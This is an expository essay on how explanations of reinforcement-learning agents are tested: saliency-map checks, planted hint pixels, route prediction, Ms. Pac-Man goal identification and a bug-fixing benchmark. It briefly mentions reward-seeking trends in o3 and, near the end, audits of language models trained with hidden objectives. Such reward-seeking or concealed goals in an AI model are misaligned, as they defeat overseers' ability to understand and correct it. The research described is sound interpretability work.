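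This may explain the trend in o3, but a trend that fits a theory is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the supposed cause. Even if the trend is easy to predict, that doesn't show what caused it. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), the most important changes in a language model's weights during reinforcement learning follow a nearly straight line. The researchers used early checkpoints to predict later ones, which made training up to 2.5 times as fast and kept more than 96% of the final reasoning ability. One could make such a forecast without knowing which tasks caused the weights to change as they did.

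Researchers could test directly whether training on a greater variety of environments increases reward-seeking. They would start runs from the same early checkpoint and give each the same amount of training, some on a few environments and others on many, then apply Højmark and colleagues' method to the trained models. They would need several runs of each kind, because two runs can differ by chance even with identical tasks.

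## How explanations are tested without a known correct answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of most agents' behaviour, so researchers test explanations indirectly. Often they just ask people whether an explanation seemed clear or satisfying. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that such ratings record opinions, and they propose measuring what people can do with an explanation. Their measures cover debugging an agent and working alongside one. Adding the checks that need no human participants gives four main tests. Suppose the explanation is that the cleaning robot goes up "to stay out of the puddle":

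| Test | On the six squares | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the agent's computation | Delete the puddle from the robot's input and see whether it goes right | Whether anyone can understand or use the explanation |
| Predicting the next action | Ask someone where the robot will go from the top middle square | Whether they know the reason or guessed |
| Identifying the goal | Ask someone to pick the robot's reward from a list | Whether they could name it without the list |
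| Helping someone correct the agent or work with it | Lower the puddle's penalty from 4 to 1, so that the robot gets wet, and see whether someone can find the fault | Whether they needed the explanation to succeed |

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. A printout of every weight in a network matches the network's computation exactly but helps nobody understand it. The explanation "the robot likes the top row" is false, but it correctly predicts the robot's first three moves.

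### Checking a saliency map against the network

Huber and colleagues used two computational tests to compare five kinds of saliency map on agents for four Atari games. The first replaces the network's weights with random ones. If the map hardly changes, it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. The second degrades the input, for example by hiding the regions a map ranks highest, and measures how much the output changes. Like StateMask's fidelity score, this second test favours methods that resemble it, since these maps are also made by altering parts of the image.

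Some researchers instead check whether an explanation agrees with the agent's behaviour, which is an easier test to pass. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) turns recorded play into a causal graph, like the ones Madumal and colleagues drew by hand for StarCraft. The graphs predicted behaviour accurately in four benchmarks, but as with the hand-drawn graphs, this doesn't show that the agent's network contains anything similar. In a small qualitative study, experts also said the graphs were useful for inspecting strategies.

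A stricter check needs an agent whose computation is partly known. Greydanus and colleagues trained such agents by planting a flaw. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari screen. The brightness of these pixels showed which move a strong agent would make. They trained one set of agents to imitate the strong agent with these hints, and a control set with random values in the same pixels. All the agents matched or beat human scores, and the researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly differed between the two sets in all three games, because only the agents with real hints depended on the top of the screen.

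The maps also helped 31 students, who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them.

| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| The one reading the hints | 48% | 26% |
| The control | 35% | 58% |
| Can't tell | 16% | 16% |

On the second viewing, 68% named the hint pixels as that agent's main source of information, though some of the change could come from seeing the agents twice, since everyone saw the plain videos first. This is about the best case for a saliency map, because the flaw was in a fixed place on the screen with nothing else there, and the question was which pixels mattered, which is what a saliency map measures.

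### Moving the tunnel

Most people who use saliency maps want to understand the agent's strategy. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that cited saliency maps as evidence. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three of the 46 were accompanied by a further experiment.

The researchers then tested three claims of their own in versions of Atari games where they could edit the game's state. Blurring pixels, by contrast, produces screens the game could never show. Before testing, the researchers wrote each claim in a falsifiable form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something, and this produces a certain behaviour.

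- *The Breakout agent aims at tunnels.* If so, the tunnel through the bricks should stay salient wherever it is. When the researchers shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they shifted them to the right, it became more so. Mirroring the whole scene didn't preserve the pattern either.
- *The Amidar agent uses the displayed score as a guide.* In this maze game, the score was often as salient as the player. The researchers froze it, randomised it, reset it at intervals or made it count down. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score hardly changed.
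- *The Amidar agent watches for enemies that come close.* Over 1,000 frames, enemies near the player were not consistently more salient than distant ones, and moving them closer had almost no effect.

The last claim had looked right to people watching the maps. A simple correlation was enough to reject it.

In the Breakout experiment, the researchers measured whether saliency followed the tunnel, but not whether the agent still steered the ball towards it. An agent could aim at tunnels while its saliency map failed to show this, or it could have learned to aim only at tunnels in the usual place. The experiment therefore undermines inferring the agent's strategy from the map, but does not establish what that strategy is. The researchers recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing those by experiment.

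### Predicting a route from examples

Asking people to predict an agent's next action is easy to set up, since running the policy gives the answer. Gyevnar and Towers list several weaknesses. People can guess the answer when there are few possible actions, and the question becomes unwieldy when there are hundreds or when actions are continuous. The explanation also can't mention the action it is meant to explain, because that would give away the answer. An agent may take thousands of actions in pursuit of a goal, so predicting one of them shows little about the whole sequence.

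Predicting a complete route avoids some of this. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025), people learned how two robots behave in small grid worlds by watching demonstrations and taking practice tests. In one world, a taxi delivers a package and loses reward for driving through mud. The control group drew the route they expected the robot to take. Another group also explained their answer in writing. A third group saw a wrong route, explained what was wrong with it and then corrected it. The wrong routes were based on common mistakes from an earlier study, such as cutting through mud because participants underestimated the penalty.

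Narayan scored predictions by whether they were optimal and by their *regret*, the return of the best route minus the return of the predicted one. On the six squares, predicting the wet route gives a regret of 7.29 − 5 = 2.29. Predicting that the robot will go up, come back down and then take the dry route gives a regret of 7.29 − 5.90 = 1.39. Both predictions are wrong, but someone who makes the second has understood that the robot avoids the puddle.

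Thirty-nine people took the first test, and 30 returned for a second a day or so later. The groups did not differ significantly on either test, or in how much they remembered. The two groups that wrote explanations got slightly more routes right on the second test than on the first, while the control group got slightly fewer. Narayan thinks this suggests that the exercises help people retain a policy. But only 8 to 12 people were left in each group, so the difference could easily be chance. Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40.

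The written answers were more informative. Most people (15) reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, for example by working out whether a detour was worth it. They generally predicted better than those who mainly copied earlier demonstrations, but only two people did that, so this comparison is weak too.

There is better evidence that the choice of examples matters. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) tested a method that keeps a running estimate of what each learner believes about the robot and chooses demonstrations based on it. The method reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline.

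Narayan's correct answers were always the best routes, so someone who knew the rewards could work out the answers without knowing anything else about the robot. Knowing the rewards wouldn't be enough to predict the delivery robot that turns back after a left turn at the fork, because its policy isn't optimal.

### Four agents in one maze

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether an explanation helps people identify an agent's goal. Nobody can look up the goal of an arbitrary agent, so they trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man using rewards they had chosen themselves. In the game, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill temporarily turns the ghosts blue, which lets the player eat them too.

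- *Eat dots:* 1 for each dot.
- *Eat energy pills and ghosts:* 1 for each pill and each blue ghost.
- *Survive:* 0.5 for every time step alive.
- *Lose a life:* −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

The researchers included the last goal because someone debugging an agent has to recognise behaviour that makes no sense to a human player. They picked 20 screens and generated four kinds of explanation of what each agent would do on each screen, which made 320 questions. A hundred people recruited online each answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation, so every question got five answers. For each question, they chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence.

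| Explanation | What people saw | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past situations | Video | 53.0% | 44 |
| Summary of expected rewards | Text and a graph | 34.9% | 9 |
| Next action | Text | 28.7% | 8 |
| Saliency map | Image | 22.5% | 5 |

Guessing would give 25% correct answers, and about 5% of people who guessed would get at least three right. People did clearly better than guessing for every goal only with the videos. They then identified the agent that ate pills and ghosts most often (69.3%) and the one that ate dots least often (40.5%). They mistook the dot-eating agent for the pill-and-ghost agent slightly more often than they identified it correctly.

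The summaries of expected rewards come from agents retrained to predict each future reward separately, with a language model putting the forecast into words. Their 34.9% looks like a modest success until one sees which answers people gave. Towers reports the counts:

| Actual goal | Chose "eat dots" | Chose "pills and ghosts" | Chose "survive" | Chose "lose a life" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | 31 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
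| Pills and ghosts | 27 | 31 | 24 | 15 |
| Survive | 42 | 27 | 27 | 6 |
| Lose a life | 10 | 16 | 24 | 51 |

People recognised the agent whose goal was to lose a life 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so a minus sign in the forecast was enough to identify it. For the other three goals, people were right 89 times out of 299 (29.8%). Anyone who noticed that the rewards were positive could rule out "lose a life" and be right a third of the time by guessing among the other three. Of the 275 answers that did rule it out, 32% were correct, which is about the same as guessing. People apparently learned little from these summaries beyond the sign of the reward.

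The next-action descriptions also did well for one goal, survival, at 46.5%, but people favored that answer, choosing "survive" for about a third of the questions where it was wrong. With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the parts of the screen people think matter for a given goal differ from those that matter in the network's decisions.

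### A clip from the agent's past

The most successful method answers a question about the present by showing what the agent did in a similar situation before. It needs a store of recorded screens and actions, and a network E, the encoder, that turns each screen into a short list of numbers. For the current screen o, the program finds the stored screen oᵢ with the smallest distance

‖E(oᵢ) − E(o)‖

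and plays the recording from there. Suppose the encoder turns the current screen into (2, 1) and two stored screens into (2, 2) and (5, 5). The distances are 1 and 5, so the program plays what followed the first of them. For Ms. Pac-Man, the lists had 16 numbers and came from the agents' own activations, so "similar" means similar to the agent's network and not necessarily to a person's eye.

An agent can have several possible futures, so the program can show more than one clip. To find another clip, it excludes every screen close in time to the first match and searches again. In an earlier survey, Towers used two five-second clips.

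The method works on an already trained agent and requires no manual labeling. But the clip shows a different situation, in which a ghost may have been in another corridor, and the agent may act differently this time. The clip also doesn't show why the agent acts as it does, so viewers have to infer the reason.

### Was it the future or the video?

The two methods designed to explain the agent's future ranked highest, and Towers concludes that such explanations were significantly more effective for identifying goals. This matches the ranking, but the ranking doesn't show that information about the future made them more effective.

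The four methods also differed in medium and in how much they showed. A viewer who watches Ms. Pac-Man eat a pill and chase the ghosts sees the agent pursuing its goal. A saliency map is a still image, and a next-action description gives a single move, such as "left". Several participants complained about this, and one wanted "movement or the wider context" with the saliency map. The reward summaries covered the next 40 steps, further ahead than either of the weaker methods, yet people still had to guess for three of the four goals.

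Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition with no explanation, and suggest that a plain description of the agent's next action can serve as one. The Ms. Pac-Man study included such a condition. For the video explanations, a fairer comparison would be a clip of the agent continuing to play from the screen in question. If people did as well with that clip as with the explanations, searching the agent's past would be useful only when nobody can run the agent.

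Researchers could separate the effect of how far ahead an explanation covers from the effect of its medium by describing the agent's next 50 moves in text to one group and showing another group a video of a single move. If the long text did nearly as well as the clips, information about the future would explain the clips' advantage. If it did no better than the reward summaries, people probably need to see behaviour to recognise a goal.

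### Confident and wrong

Towers and colleagues found that people's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.159 across participants. The relationship depended on the explanation. With the videos, people were right 31% of the time when unconfident and 60% when very confident. With the saliency maps, they were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, but only 24% of those were right, which is what guessing would achieve.

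Ratings of the methods were also a poor guide to people's accuracy. People rated the next-action descriptions almost as highly as the videos for understanding (3.50 against 3.56 out of 5), though their accuracy was 24 points lower with the descriptions. The reward summaries had the lowest ratings on every question but the second-highest accuracy.

People's ratings of explanations can agree with their performance, but showing this requires measuring both. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), people answered questions about teams of agents, such as when a team in a search-and-rescue scenario would do a task. Those who saw the paper's new explanations made more correct predictions and rated the explanations higher than a baseline.

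The Ms. Pac-Man study is also limited because each participant answered only four questions per method, some found the instructions confusing, and there was no attention check halfway through. Its agents sometimes performed poorly at their own goals, which would make any explanation of them harder to understand.

### Solving puzzles and repairing agents

The saliency method that left people guessing in Ms. Pac-Man had done well in a different test. Towers describes an experiment by the method's developers in which 40 chess players solved puzzles with or without pieces highlighted on the board. They solved 57% of the puzzles without highlights and 72% with this method's highlights, and were about ten seconds faster with them. With highlights from an older saliency method, they solved only 25%, far fewer than with no explanation.

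Neither result alone settles how well the method works. Highlighting the pieces that matter for a strong chess move can help someone find that move, even if they learn nothing about the program that chose it. In Ms. Pac-Man, two agents with different goals may both depend on the same nearby ghost, so highlighting it reveals little about either agent's goal.

Using an explanation to repair an agent is a more demanding test. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark in which a coding language model receives a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method. The model can use the method as often as its budget allows before submitting a repair. The score is the repaired agent's performance. The paper describes the design but reports no results yet.

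One planned fault sets the discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99 in a grid with treasures worth 10 and 1. A large treasure two steps away is then worth 0.3² × 10 = 0.9 to the agent, less than the 1 it gets for taking a small treasure immediately. With the intended factor, the large treasure would be worth 9.8. An observer would see only that the agent tends to take small treasures, and several other planned faults produce the same behavior.

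A programmer might fix this fault without any explanation, by reading the settings and noticing the 0.3. Rachum and colleagues therefore include a condition with no explanation method and another in which the programmer is told what is wrong. A useful method should produce results between those of these two conditions. They have reason to expect that many methods won't, because in an earlier benchmark for language models that they cite, no explanation method beat having no explanation.

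### From planted faults to unknown ones

In the tests with hint pixels, Ms. Pac-Man's four rewards, the broken treasure hunter and the driving agent with a hidden switch to a second policy, researchers know the flaw or the training reward because it was built into the test. They still don't know the correct explanation of any particular action.

Even the agent's goal is not certain, because an agent trained to survive may have learned something narrower, such as keeping away from the nearest ghost. An explanation that showed this accurately might lead people to pick an answer marked wrong on the list, so the explanation would count as a failure.

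There are also good reasons to doubt that success on planted cases carries over to unfamiliar agents. Towers and colleagues chose goals that were easy to describe and should lead to visibly different behaviour, and the right one was always among four options. Someone studying an unfamiliar agent has no such list, and the agent's goal may be a mixture or something nobody has a word for.

False alarms are a bigger problem when flaws are rare. Suppose a method leads people to flag 90% of flawed agents and 20% of sound ones. In an experiment where half the agents have a planted flaw, 82% of the flagged agents are flawed. If only one agent in 50 has such a flaw in ordinary use, the figure falls to 8%. Experiments with planted flaws therefore also need sound agents, like the control agents with random hint pixels, to measure how often people see a flaw that isn't there.

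The usual reply is that planted cases can at least show that a method fails. If people can't pick out a known goal from four very different ones, there is little reason to trust them to identify an unknown goal without a list of options. I think this reply is right but limited, and the field would benefit from more such negative results.

Rachum and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave language models a hidden flaw or objective and investigators tried to find it. Tools that scored well when tested alone often failed to help an automated investigator. In another set of tests, most methods of examining the model's internals did no better than questioning the model on the same budget.

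A failed test is evidence against an explanation method only for the use that the researchers tested. Saliency maps failed to reveal goals in Ms. Pac-Man, but they revealed the hint pixels, and one kind helped chess players.

Repairs can also test an explanation of a flaw that nobody planted. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their weak Ms. Pac-Man agents weren't tracking the ghosts, which led them to check the reward and find that it included no penalty for being caught by one. They left the repair to future work, but a simple test would be to add a penalty, train the agent again, and see whether it starts to avoid ghosts and whether the ghosts now show up in its saliency maps.
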